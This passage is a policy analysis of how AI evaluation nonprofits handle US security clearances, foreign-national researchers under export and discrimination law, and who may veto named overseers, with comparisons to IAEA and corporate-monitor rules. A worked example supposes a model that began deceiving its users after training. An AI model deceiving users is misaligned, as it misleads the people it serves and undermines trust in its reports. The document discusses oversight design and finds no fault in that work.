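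The evidence comes mainly from Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). It has nine questions, and a false answer can be a crime. GSA's catalogue entry for the form, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), lists a February 2026 revision, so applicants should check whether the numbering below still applies.

The form counts anyone who isn't a US citizen as a foreign person, including green card holders. It also counts American organisations under foreign control, such as a charity that a foreign philanthropist controls. A personal gift from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety research, would therefore count as foreign.

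Question 1 covers foreign holdings of 5% or more. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so it can normally answer no. But evaluators don't always stay nonprofits. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, an American type of company that can have investors but also commits to a public purpose. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, with nine other investors. The announcement doesn't mention clearances, but any evaluator that makes this change and might want a clearance has to start tracking each investor's nationality and percentage stake.

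Question 2 covers holdings of 10% or more in foreign organisations. An overseas branch that is legally part of the nonprofit probably doesn't count, but a foreign subsidiary does.

Questions 3, 4 and 8 are about people. An evaluator with a foreign director or senior manager must answer yes to question 3 and describe that person's past professional, academic and family ties to the other managers. Question 4 covers the power to appoint directors or control decisions, even if it has never been used, so an evaluator must answer yes if a foreign funder has the right to choose a board member. Question 8 also applies to American managers who hold a post with a foreign organisation or advise one. A director who is a visiting professor at Oxford would have to report the share of her time she spends there and how often she visits.

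Almost every evaluator would have to answer yes to question 5, which covers any contract, grant or other arrangement with a foreign person, including sponsoring an employee's visa. Nonprofits must also break down their foreign members by country and identify any foreigners with special rights. Organisations can summarise minor arrangements by country, but they must identify foreign suppliers of services such as accounting, recruiting and computing. The official estimate for completing the form is 100 minutes, but MITRE's interviewees said it takes months. Industry members told NISPPAC in March that the question on foreign agreements alone took months of internal coordination.

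Question 6 covers debts and other obligations to foreign persons, including loans from American lenders that foreigners control. Question 7 covers income, and a nonprofit must count gifts. It must answer yes if 5% or more of last year's income came from one foreign source, or 15% or more from all foreign sources together. Foundations often give large grants to few recipients, so a single foreign grant can be enough to reach 5%. Question 9 covers any other route to foreign influence. An evaluator should use it to disclose, for example, a foreign funder's right to read reports before publication.

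The Pentagon wants to use this form more widely. In May 2026 it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026), and it took comments until July. Contractors seeking work worth more than $5 million would have to disclose their owners and foreign ties, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *DoD's FOCI Expansion Proposal* (2026). Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026) adds that the rule would cover unclassified contracts and, if a senior official saw a security risk, some commercial ones. An evaluator with a $6 million Pentagon contract to test ordinary commercial models might then have to complete the form even if it handled no classified information. Contractors disagree about how to calculate the $5 million, and MITRE has asked for immediate guidance.

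### Remedies, from light to heavy

Answering yes doesn't disqualify an organisation. Officials consider all the answers together, along with the sensitivity of the information, the organisation's record, the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, and any security agreement between the two governments. A grant from a British foundation would therefore worry them much less than an equal grant from a foundation in China.

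The best-known remedies were written for companies with foreign shareholders. The eCFR text of Part 117 lists other measures for foreign influence without ownership. An organisation might end a contract, repay a debt, increase its American income, or show that it could survive without its foreign funder. It might also make particular directors responsible for security or separate the team that does classified work. Officials can combine these measures and add others, so they could use some of the shareholder remedies if a foreign funder had a right to a board seat.

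| Remedy | When it fits | What happens to the board | Limits on classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to funding, contracts or internal organisation | Foreign influence without ownership | Usually the same directors, perhaps with a security committee | Whatever officials agree |
| Board resolution | A foreign shareholder too small to elect a director | Same directors, who certify every year that the shareholder has no access | None |
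| Security control agreement | A foreign party entitled to a board seat but not in control | At least one outside director, who must be a cleared US citizen | None |
| Special security agreement | A foreign party in control | The owner keeps some seats but not a majority | The most sensitive categories, including Top Secret, may need a separate finding that access serves the national interest |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | A foreign party in control, where the government wants it kept out of management | Cleared US citizens hold the owner's votes and join the board | None |

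The proxy agreement takes most power away from the owner but allows the most access. The owner may keep a say only over major events such as a sale, merger or bankruptcy. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* explains that a voting trust works in almost the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the trustees.

Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must live in the United States, hold a clearance, have government approval and have had no earlier involvement with the organisation or its foreign owner. The *ODPH white paper* from the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, describes the factors the agency intended to consider when judging nominees. The three heavier agreements also require a permanent committee of cleared directors to oversee security. Its chair must agree to the choice of security officer and report to the government every year, including on changes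 in key staff.

These directors are there to protect classified information, but they also vote on the budget, the choice of chief executive and whether to take on a lab as a client. One government-approved director has 14% of the votes on a board of seven, but would have a third on a board of three, the size of Apollo's board in January.

Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats, and a sixth if the board grows, for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission ahead of other interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first. A mission director could not automatically serve as a government-approved director too, because the regulation excludes anyone with a previous role in the organisation, so an evaluator that wanted both kinds of director would need two seats.

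MITRE's interviewees complained that outside directors and security committees have too little authority, and that DCSA insists on approving routine decisions they could make themselves. Giving them more authority would save time and make an evaluator more independent, since fewer of its everyday decisions would need an official's consent.

### RAND, MITRE and British contractors

Nonprofits have held American clearances for decades. RAND began as a project inside Douglas Aircraft and became an independent nonprofit in 1948, partly because Douglas's sales of planes to the Air Force created a conflict of interest. It does classified research for the Pentagon and also publishes openly. Its foreign links haven't prevented the classified work. RAND has a European arm in Cambridge, England, and Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, has served on its board.

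MITRE and RAND both run federally funded research and development centres, which are long-term research organisations that an agency sponsors under special rules. These centres are a closer model for AI evaluators than ordinary contractors are. The rules give them unusual access to government data and companies' proprietary data, but require them to be free of conflicts of interest and bar them from competing with private firms for ordinary federal contracts. An AI evaluator under similar rules could examine rival labs without competing with them.

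The comparison has limits. RAND has well over a thousand employees and MITRE several thousand, so each can afford a full security department. Both depend heavily on federal money, and the rules require the centres they run to disclose their affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. Such disclosure would be awkward for an evaluator that also had to judge that agency's testing.

In Britain, a contractor that keeps SECRET or higher material on its own premises needs a Facility Security Clearance, long known as List X. A contracting authority must sponsor the clearance, and the contractor must name a board-level contact and a security controller. A firm whose staff see classified material only at government offices can use a lighter scheme, Industry Personnel Security Assurance, which lets it manage their vetting. An American nonprofit in the same position needs the full facility clearance, but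 not approval to store classified material.

The British approach fits short assessments better, because evaluators would usually do their classified work at an agency or at a lab's secure site. But it wouldn't help a British evaluator obtain US classified information. Only organisations formed under US law and located in the United States can hold a US facility clearance, so the two governments would have to arrange access.

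### A worked example

An imaginary American nonprofit evaluator has 40 staff and an annual income of $12 million. Two of its seven directors are foreign citizens who work at universities abroad. It receives 15% of its income, or $1.8 million, from one foreign foundation, and has an office in London. An agency wants six of its staff to run classified cyber tests and agrees to sponsor it.

| Question on the form | Answer | Reason |
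|---|---|---|
| 1. Foreign owners | No | Nobody owns shares |
| 2. Holdings in foreign organisations | Depends | Yes if the London office is a separate British company; probably no if it is a branch |
| 3. Foreign directors or managers | Yes | Two directors |
| 4. Foreign power over appointments or decisions | Depends | Yes if the foundation can choose a director, or if a foreign manager in London can sign contracts for the nonprofit |
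| 5. Foreign agreements | Yes | The grant, the London lease, staff visas |
| 6. Foreign debts and obligations | Probably yes | Rent owed to a British landlord |
| 7. Foreign income | Yes to both parts | 15% is three times the limit for one source and exactly reaches the limit for all sources |
| 8. Managers with foreign posts | Yes | Both foreign directors work for universities abroad |
| 9. Anything else | Depends | Yes if, for example, the foundation sees drafts |

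Five answers on the form are yes or probably yes, and three more could be. The bylaws are worth checking before anyone completes it. The two foreign directors on the seven-member board can't pass anything by themselves, but they might be able to block a decision. If changing the bylaws takes two-thirds of the board, the five American directors have just enough votes. If it takes three-quarters, six votes are needed, and the two foreign directors together have a veto, which the nonprofit could remove at one meeting.

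Reducing the foreign share of its income would be much harder. To keep the whole grant and fall below 5%, the nonprofit would have to raise its total income above $36 million. If its other income stayed the same, it would have to cut the grant to about $530,000. Neither is worth doing just to change an answer on the form. The nonprofit would do better to show officials that the foundation has no say over its work and that it could continue without the foundation's money, for instance by holding a year of the grant in reserve.

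If the foundation is in a friendly country and has no right to appoint anyone, the remedy is likely to be light. The board would formally exclude the two foreign directors from classified information, and they would have to stay out of decisions on classified contracts. A committee of cleared American directors would oversee the classified work, and the London office would have no access to the classified team's computers. If the foundation could appoint a director, officials would probably want something like a security control agreement, with at least one outside director they approve. If a hostile government controlled the foundation, officials might refuse clearance unless the nonprofit gave up the money. DCSA has published no decision about an AI evaluator, so these are judgements based on the text of the rules.

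Timing is the bigger obstacle. If the agency submits its request on 1 January 2027, the clearance would come between October 2027 and July 2028, based on Cooley GO's ranges. MITRE found that reviewing and remedying foreign ties alone commonly takes 40 weeks or more. On DCSA's targets, the same steps would finish around 1 March.

### A separate cleared affiliate

The nonprofit could instead set up a second American nonprofit just for classified work, with eight staff and an all-American board. Normally a parent organisation needs a clearance at least as high as its subsidiary's. But under another federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 2004 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), the government can exclude the parent from classified information when the subsidiary does all the classified work. The parent could then keep its foreign directors, its London office and its foundation grant.

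The affiliate's form would be much cleaner, with no foreign directors, overseas office or direct foreign grant. But officials must consider everything relevant to the risk, so they would look at where the parent's money comes from. If the parent gave the affiliate $2 million a year from general funds, about $300,000 of that would in effect come from the foreign foundation. The parent should fund the affiliate entirely from American donations, or the affiliate should fund itself from its own contracts.

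Separation would also protect the labs, because government inspectors would have the right to examine the affiliate's premises but not the parent's offices, where evaluators keep their notes on a lab's systems. The parent's other 32 staff could keep publishing without an official reviewing their work for classified information.

However, the two halves couldn't share what they learn. If the affiliate found that a model could plan a serious cyberattack, its staff might be unable to tell colleagues who were testing the same model for the lab. The parent's board would be responsible for an organisation whose most important findings it couldn't read. A second board, a second set of accounts and a separate clearance would also be expensive for an organisation of 40 people, and the affiliate could lose its clearance after a year without classified work. A separate affiliate makes sense only if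 the nonprofit expects classified work every year.

For a single assessment, the agency could engage the evaluators individually as consultants. Part 117 doesn't apply to consultants an agency hires directly, so the agency would clear each one under its own procedures and the nonprofit would need no facility clearance. A cleared contractor could engage them instead, but they could then see classified material only on that contractor's premises or on approved visits. Under either arrangement, the evaluators would answer to the agency or the contractor for the classified work, and the nonprofit couldn't check or endorse their findings. The evaluators should therefore agree in writing beforehand who controls the report and whether an unclassified version will be published.

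## Admitting foreign-national researchers

An evaluation nonprofit can usually keep a foreign director away from classified work fairly easily. Doing without foreign researchers would be far harder, because many advanced AI experts work outside their country of birth.

### How many people this affects

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that roughly 70% of the leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that people from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022, up from 27% in 2019. Americans made up 37%, up from 31%.

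Neither CSET nor MacroPolo measured citizenship. CSET's figure includes an Indian-born professor who became a US citizen in 1995, and MacroPolo classifies researchers by where they took their first degree. Both figures probably overstate the share who lack US citizenship, by an unknown amount. They are also a poor guide to who works at the labs. About 74% of the top researchers in CSET's *Voices of Innovation* held university posts, and most were late in their careers or retired. Antena 3's Romanian article *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* wrongly applies the MacroPolo figures to the labs' employees in its opening.

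The labs don't publish the nationalities of their staff. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it set up its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China. That is a hand-picked group at one company, but it is hard to imagine staffing it from American-born researchers alone. Nobody seems to have counted evaluators by nationality either, but they come from much the same field, and one evaluator, Apollo Research, began in London.

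### Clearances and citizenship

Under Executive Order 12968, only US citizens, including naturalised and dual citizens, can hold a US security clearance. Permanent residents (green card holders) cannot.

The exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which officials can grant to a noncitizen with rare expertise that a particular contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available. It goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence and nuclear weapon information. Investigators must be able to check the past ten years of the person's life, and the holder may see only information that the United States could release to her country. A British cyber expert might therefore get one, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly couldn't, however long she had lived in America, because the United States shares practically no classified information with China.

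An evaluator who handles only a lab's unclassified secrets needs no clearance, so none of this applies to her.

### Deemed exports

Export controls can affect a foreign researcher even if her work is unclassified. If a lab in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in its own office, US officials treat this as a deemed export, meaning an export to that person's country. The rule mainly concerns people on temporary visas and doesn't cover green card holders, refugees or people with asylum.

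Not all of a lab's confidential information is controlled. Sharing most of its training code with a foreign national probably needs no licence, though sharing its knowledge of advanced chips might. Biological information is harder to share. Lawfare reported in December 2025 that sharing some of it with a Canadian or British expert in San Francisco can require government permission, which can take a month or more, far longer than the four days SecureBio had with Astra.

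Models make this harder because they can produce controlled information on request. An evaluator who asks an unreleased model about nerve agents doesn't know beforehand whether the answer will be a textbook paragraph or information that needs a licence. Just Security recommends that labs adapt the technology control plans that defence and chip companies have used for decades. These plans set out who may see which technology and how the company screens those people. An AI lab would also log what people ask its internal models and what the models answer.

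Where a foreign evaluator does need a licence, the lab must apply for her individually, send her résumé, and keep her off the controlled work while it waits. Exceptions cover some releases to citizens of partner countries, but there is no equivalent for Chinese citizens. The State Department's separate arms regulations are stricter, with a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that labs may have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not from models in general.

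The rules on model weights are less settled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes an exemption for permanent employees of organisations based in favoured countries, but a visiting evaluator might not have qualified. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, so no general licence requirement for weights is in effect.

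On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that it included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. DW reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and deal with them.

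The legal basis for the Commerce Department's controls on AI models is doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department appeared to be treating a model itself as controlled technology for the first time. The department also counted remote use of a model as an export, although it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests at least some members think the department lacks that power now.

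Whatever the courts decide, any lab could receive a similar letter with little warning. A lab that hosts evaluators should record each one's citizenship and immigration status in advance, so that it can stop access for only the people a new order covers.

### Discrimination law

Recording someone's citizenship status is lawful, but under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, an employer with at least four employees generally can't refuse to hire her because of it. The law protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and green card holders, though green card holders lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. It doesn't protect people on temporary visas. An employer may still insist on citizenship where a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

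Export controls rarely give an employer a reason to reject green card holders, since the rules treat them the same as citizens. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that its export checks had discriminated against noncitizens. The Justice Department also sued SpaceX that year for refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum, but dropped the case in 2025.

An evaluation nonprofit therefore can't advertise for "US citizens only" merely because its staff will read a lab's confidential code, though it could for jobs on a classified contract. The lab's position is less clear, because it isn't hiring the evaluator when it refuses her access. Other laws may still apply, since federal law bans discrimination by national origin and some courts have read a much older civil rights law as protecting noncitizens when they make contracts.

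| The evaluator's status | Classified material | Export-controlled technology | A lab's other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, including naturalised and dual citizens | Can apply through a sponsor | No licence | No nationality rule |
| Green card holder, refugee or person with asylum | Limited Access Authorization only, in rare cases | No licence | No nationality rule, and usually protected against citizenship discrimination in hiring |
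| British citizen on a work visa | Limited Access Authorization only, in rare cases | Sometimes needs a licence, though exceptions may apply | No nationality rule |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Practically never | Often needs a licence; the State Department refuses for arms data | No nationality rule |

The last column could change for a particular model if the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one in June.

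### What government testing bodies do

The American government has become stricter about its own foreign researchers this year. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where foreigners usually work as visiting associates because a 1976 executive order reserves most federal civil service posts for citizens. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) quotes an anonymous official's estimate that about 500 of NIST's nearly 6,000 scientists, staff and associates are international guest researchers.

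In February a senior NIST manager confirmed at a staff meeting that noncitizens would be limited to three years, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). The limit is retroactive, so someone who arrived in early 2023 had already reached it. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected in a letter that the change would also limit how companies can work with the agency, and cited press reports of a risk framework based on country of origin. NIST told Boulder Reporting Lab that it wanted to minimise "risk to the nation", and the agency's acting director said that research security protocols were still under review.

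CAISI doesn't seem to have published nationality rules of its own. If NIST's three-year limit applies to CAISI's associates, CAISI will lose foreign testers just as they become experienced. The limit is also an odd way to prevent spying, since a spy could do a great deal of damage in the first year.

Britain's AISI has more room to hire foreign nationals. Ordinary civil service rules admit British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work, and many Europeans who already live in Britain. American and Chinese citizens are not in those groups, but departments can make exceptions for people with exceptional qualifications, and AISI's job advertisements have encouraged people of any nationality to apply. British vetting includes a residence requirement, which a Chinese citizen who had lived in London for ten years would meet even for Developed Vetting. Officers could still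 refuse her on other grounds, and some posts are only for British nationals.

### Whether nationality predicts betrayal

In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer who worked at OpenAI. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room and was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. He has not been convicted, and the announced charge is not espionage.

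*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the arrested man had lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card, so deemed-export rules wouldn't have applied to him. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wants labs to consider hiring limits like those in aerospace, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. But aerospace companies can generally employ green card holders, so that standard would have admitted him too.

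Coxon also said he was 90% sure that Chinese spies already work at both labs. He offered no public evidence, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, as Antena 3 reported. The danger from China is real, though. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing the company's AI secrets.

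Katherine Herbig studied 209 Americans who spied, but she did not study foreigners, so her work can't tell us whether foreigners are more likely to spy. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people who spied on the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60% were foreign-born, while immigrants made up roughly an eighth of the population in those years, so immigrants spied at around ten times the rate of native-born people.

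That is the best statistical argument for treating origin as a risk factor, and advocates of open hiring should take it seriously. But it supports a nationality rule less well than it first appears to. Even among immigrants, the rate was less than one person in a million a year. Investigators may look harder at some groups than others, which would inflate the difference. Nowrasteh also counted by birthplace, so his foreign-born spies include naturalised Americans, whom a ban on noncitizens would not exclude.

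### One researcher, three policies

Suppose a lab asks a nonprofit to find out why a model started deceiving its users after a long training run. The work involves no classified information. The best person for the job specialises in analysing training runs, and can often use the logs, the data and saved versions of the model to work out when a behaviour appeared and what caused it. She is a Chinese citizen who has lived in California for ten years, and her parents live in Chengdu.

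**Exclusion by nationality** is quick, cheap and easy to explain. The best argument for it comes from eleven US senators who asked the Energy Department in January to ban Chinese citizens from its national laboratories. According to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), they argued that China's security laws force citizens to help its intelligence services, and that vetting can't protect against a government that puts pressure on people abroad. This argument is serious because vetting tests a researcher's honesty, and even an honest researcher might give way if police visited her father.

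The police can put pressure on her because her parents live in Chengdu, whatever her citizenship. If she became an American next year, the ban would no longer apply to her, but the police would have the same power over her. Lab staff with parents in China face the same pressure. Suppose 60 of the employees who can read the lab's training code are Chinese citizens (an assumed figure). If she and they are equally exposed, keeping her out lowers the number of people at risk from 61 to 60, or by less than 2%.

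If the lab excludes her, it loses the person most likely to explain the deception and might push her towards the country it fears. In 1950 American officials revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. They let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile programme. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that researchers who lose federal grants on security grounds become free, and more inclined, to look for money elsewhere. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that leading Chinese-origin AI researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed so far, although more of their peers now seem to be choosing not to come.

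**Individual assessment** would look at what she does and whom she knows. Just Security points to a provision in the arms regulations that allows some transfers after a check for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing ties to a government's agents, or business interests. For most lab employees, Just Security would check only their status and official watch lists, keeping the closer review for people who query unreleased models or could move the weights. Our researcher would probably get the closer review, in which she would have to explain her calls and visits to her parents, any Chinese funding, and any approach from a Chinese recruitment programme.

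This might have worked better than a nationality rule in the OpenAI case, if the allegations are true, because a reviewer checking foreign ties would have asked about the Saudi contact. But he could have lied, and a private company has no way to read his messages. California law also complicates this kind of investigation, because an employer who hires an outside firm to do it must tell the candidate what it covers, get her written consent and let her ask for a copy. But Just Security reports that one security specialist told the Senate that counter-espionage findings shouldn't go to the candidate, and it suggests that the government keep the sensitive details and send the lab only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but the researcher could then lose her job on evidence she never sees. She should at least be able to ask someone independent to review it.

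**Restriction by task** would let her work on this one training run, on the lab's machines, without access to the weights, the lab's security arrangements or any test involving weapons. If her analysis required data on pathogens, a colleague would take over. This policy suits her well because analysing a training run rarely requires such access.

Some risk remains, because an expert can remember more of a lab's training methods than a novice could. The lab could reduce that risk by giving her the records of the training run without the source code, and by having her ask for code only where the records aren't enough. She would work more slowly, but she would still be doing the job the nonprofit sent her to do.

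The best policy is to assess her individually and then restrict her by task, with the same limits for everyone else in her role. Nationality should matter only where the law requires it, for classified material or a licence. Excluding her would make more sense if the government had specific evidence that Chinese intelligence was targeting her, or if the lab had already moved its own Chinese staff off the training code.

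### When outsiders face stricter rules than staff

A lab that excluded her would, oddly, be keeping her from reading training code that its own Chinese employees might have helped write.

Labs don't seem to exclude external evaluators by nationality much at present. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a nationality rule for evaluators. OpenAI's terms for professional services restrict where subcontractors may recruit, but not which passports their staff hold. Ordinary export rules also apply equally to a foreign employee and a foreign evaluator on the same kind of visa.

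In a letter to Anthropic on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted the company's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. Everyone else remained under the controls until 30 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and later reports. During those days, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could use the model without a licence, but a Canadian at an evaluator that wasn't on the list would have needed one. It isn't publicly known whether any evaluator was on the list.

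If a government required every embedded evaluator to hold a clearance, foreign nationals could go on building the models, but almost none could check them. The labs probably could not accept the same rule for their own staff. According to Just Security, administration officials earlier this year floated a ban on foreign employees' access to the most advanced models, but industry resistance kept it out of the June executive order. Evaluators are a much smaller group and would find it harder to resist a clearance requirement.

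Several reasons to be stricter with evaluators than with staff apply equally to American and foreign evaluators. An evaluator may see the weak points in a lab's security, which most employees never see, and may work at two competing labs in the same year. The lab has also known its own employees for longer. These reasons justify tighter limits on what every evaluator can see and take away.

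## Deciding who may reject a named overseer

A lab may not want a particular researcher as an overseer even if she satisfies every rule on nationality, passes the lab's background check and declares all her interests. Someone must then make the final decision on whether she can serve. Arms-control treaties call this step designation. The inspecting body proposes a named inspector, and the party to be inspected accepts or refuses her. Existing schemes range from giving the inspected party a complete veto to giving it no say.

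### The lab approves each person

OpenAI has final approval over the members of at least one outside team. Mother Jones reported in November that OpenAI approves each member of its assessors' teams "in many cases", but did not say which cases. Transluce's published terms confirm this for its own staff, whom OpenAI must review and approve before the pilot begins. It is less clear whether OpenAI has the same power over people from METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

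As Transluce describes them, the terms set no deadline for OpenAI's decision, don't limit the number of refusals, and don't require OpenAI to explain a refusal. Transluce can take disagreements about access, redactions "or other conditions" to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. This presumably covers disputes over a rejected researcher. The committee is more neutral than the executives, but it is still part of OpenAI.

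No refusal seems to have become public, but this is weak evidence that the power to refuse does no harm, because an organisation that wants access will avoid proposing anyone it expects the lab to reject. If a Transluce researcher had spent the past year attacking OpenAI on television, Transluce would probably not propose her, and OpenAI would not have to reject her.

OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can interview freely. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that this matters because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. Evaluators with little experience of training runs need that help most, so a lab that can choose both the evaluators and the employees they interview has two ways to keep a weakness hidden.

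### The state objects to names on a list

A state can reject individual IAEA inspectors, even though they work for an international body. The rules are in INFCIRC/153, the model text from the early 1970s that most countries' inspection agreements follow. Under paragraph 85, the agency's Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state should reply within 30 days, and the Director General can designate only the people the state accepts.

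Paragraph 9 lets the state object to an inspector at any time, even after accepting them, without giving a reason. The agency must then propose someone else. The only limit is that if repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, "with a view to appropriate action". The paragraph doesn't define how many refusals are too many or what the action might be.

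The Additional Protocol, a 1997 text that gives the agency wider access in countries that adopt it, changes what happens when a state doesn't answer. Under Article 11, the agency can treat an inspector as designated unless the state rejects her within three months of hearing that the Board has approved her. A state that misses the deadline can still ask the agency to withdraw her later.

Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets tighter rules. A state has 30 days to object to a proposed inspector and, as with the IAEA, doesn't have to give reasons. Silence again counts as consent. If the state objects to someone it has already accepted, the objection takes effect 30 days later. Once notified of an inspection, the state can't remove anyone from that inspection's team. It must also accept enough inspectors to allow for rotation, and if its refusals hamper the work,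 the Director-General must take the matter to the organisation's Executive Council.

The ban on late objections matters because the make-up of a team can reveal what it is looking for. If the list includes three specialists in nerve agents, a government with something to hide in that field has a motive to object to all three.

### Iran's refusals

By 2023 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Inspecting its enrichment plants took skill. In January that year, on an unannounced visit to the underground plant at Fordow, IAEA inspectors found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without declaring it.

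On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors, having removed another shortly before. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said Iran had in effect removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, who had unique knowledge of enrichment. He accepted that the agreement formally allowed this, but strongly condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented and said it seriously affected the agency's ability to do its work.

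Iran's foreign ministry replied that the country had used a right the agreement gave it. It accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of using the agency's board for political ends. The four had led a statement at the board that week urging Iran to cooperate. According to press reports, the inspectors Iran removed were French and German.

Grossi asked Iran to reconsider. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, answered in November 2023 that Iran had acted within its rights but that he was exploring ways to address the request. In June 2024, nearly nine months after the withdrawals, the board passed a resolution calling on Iran to reverse them. When Grossi visited Tehran in November 2024, Iran agreed to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors. The board passed another resolution criticising Iran a week later, and in February 2025 the agency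 reported that Iran had not accepted the four.

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly for failing to declare nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. By the time Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, named inspectors were only a small part of the dispute.

Nobody knows what the refused inspectors would have found. The agency kept inspecting the enrichment plants with other staff, and the main evidence of harm is Grossi's word. He was an interested party, but also the person best placed to know. An earlier episode gives his claim some support. In January 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, Iran refused 38 inspectors at once, and the agency said it still had enough. The 2023 refusals covered far fewer people but caused much more alarm because of who they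 were.

Neither the Additional Protocol nor the Chemical Weapons Convention would have solved the problem. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and the protocol lets a state withdraw its consent to an inspector anyway. The convention's rule on late objections would have kept the inspectors on any visit the agency had already announced, but not on later ones.

### The company draws up the shortlist

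When a company settles a criminal bribery or fraud case, the US Justice Department sometimes requires it to pay for a corporate monitor. The monitor is an outsider, often a former prosecutor, who checks for a few years whether the company is keeping its promises. Monitors see confidential records and interview staff, much as embedded evaluators do.

In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, gave the job of monitoring the medical device maker Zimmer to the firm of John Ashcroft, who had been his boss as attorney general. Zimmer expected to pay the firm between $28 million and $52 million. After the resulting row, the Justice Department told prosecutors in a 2008 memo to use committees and avoid conflicts of interest when choosing monitors.

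Under the selection policy that the department's Criminal Division adopted in 2018, the company proposes three candidates and may say which it prefers. Prosecutors interview them and recommend one. A standing committee reviews the choice, and senior officials approve it. If the candidates are unsuitable, the company must propose others. It must also promise not to employ the monitor for a minimum period after the job ends, which was two years under the 2018 policy and has been three since a 2023 revision.

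This procedure keeps a prosecutor from giving the work to a friend, but it gives the company a great deal of power because the company chooses the candidates. Officials can reject a bad candidate, but they never see the good ones the company left out. The company also can't easily propose a tough overseer, because its managers and shareholders would ask why it had volunteered for more scrutiny than it needed to accept.

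The department tried a different order in its 2024 plea agreement with Boeing over the 737 MAX aircraft. The government would choose six candidates, and Boeing could strike one. A federal judge rejected the agreement that December, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor, so the method was never tested. It still looks like the better design for AI evaluators, because a lab with one strike can remove a person it can't accept without shaping the rest of the list.

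### Inspectors whom nobody can refuse

Operators of American nuclear plants have no say in who their resident inspectors are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigns inspectors to a site, usually for no more than seven years, and 10 CFR 50.70 requires the operator to let them in. The operator must also give them rent-free office space, with heating, lighting and cleaning included, and make sure its staff don't tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

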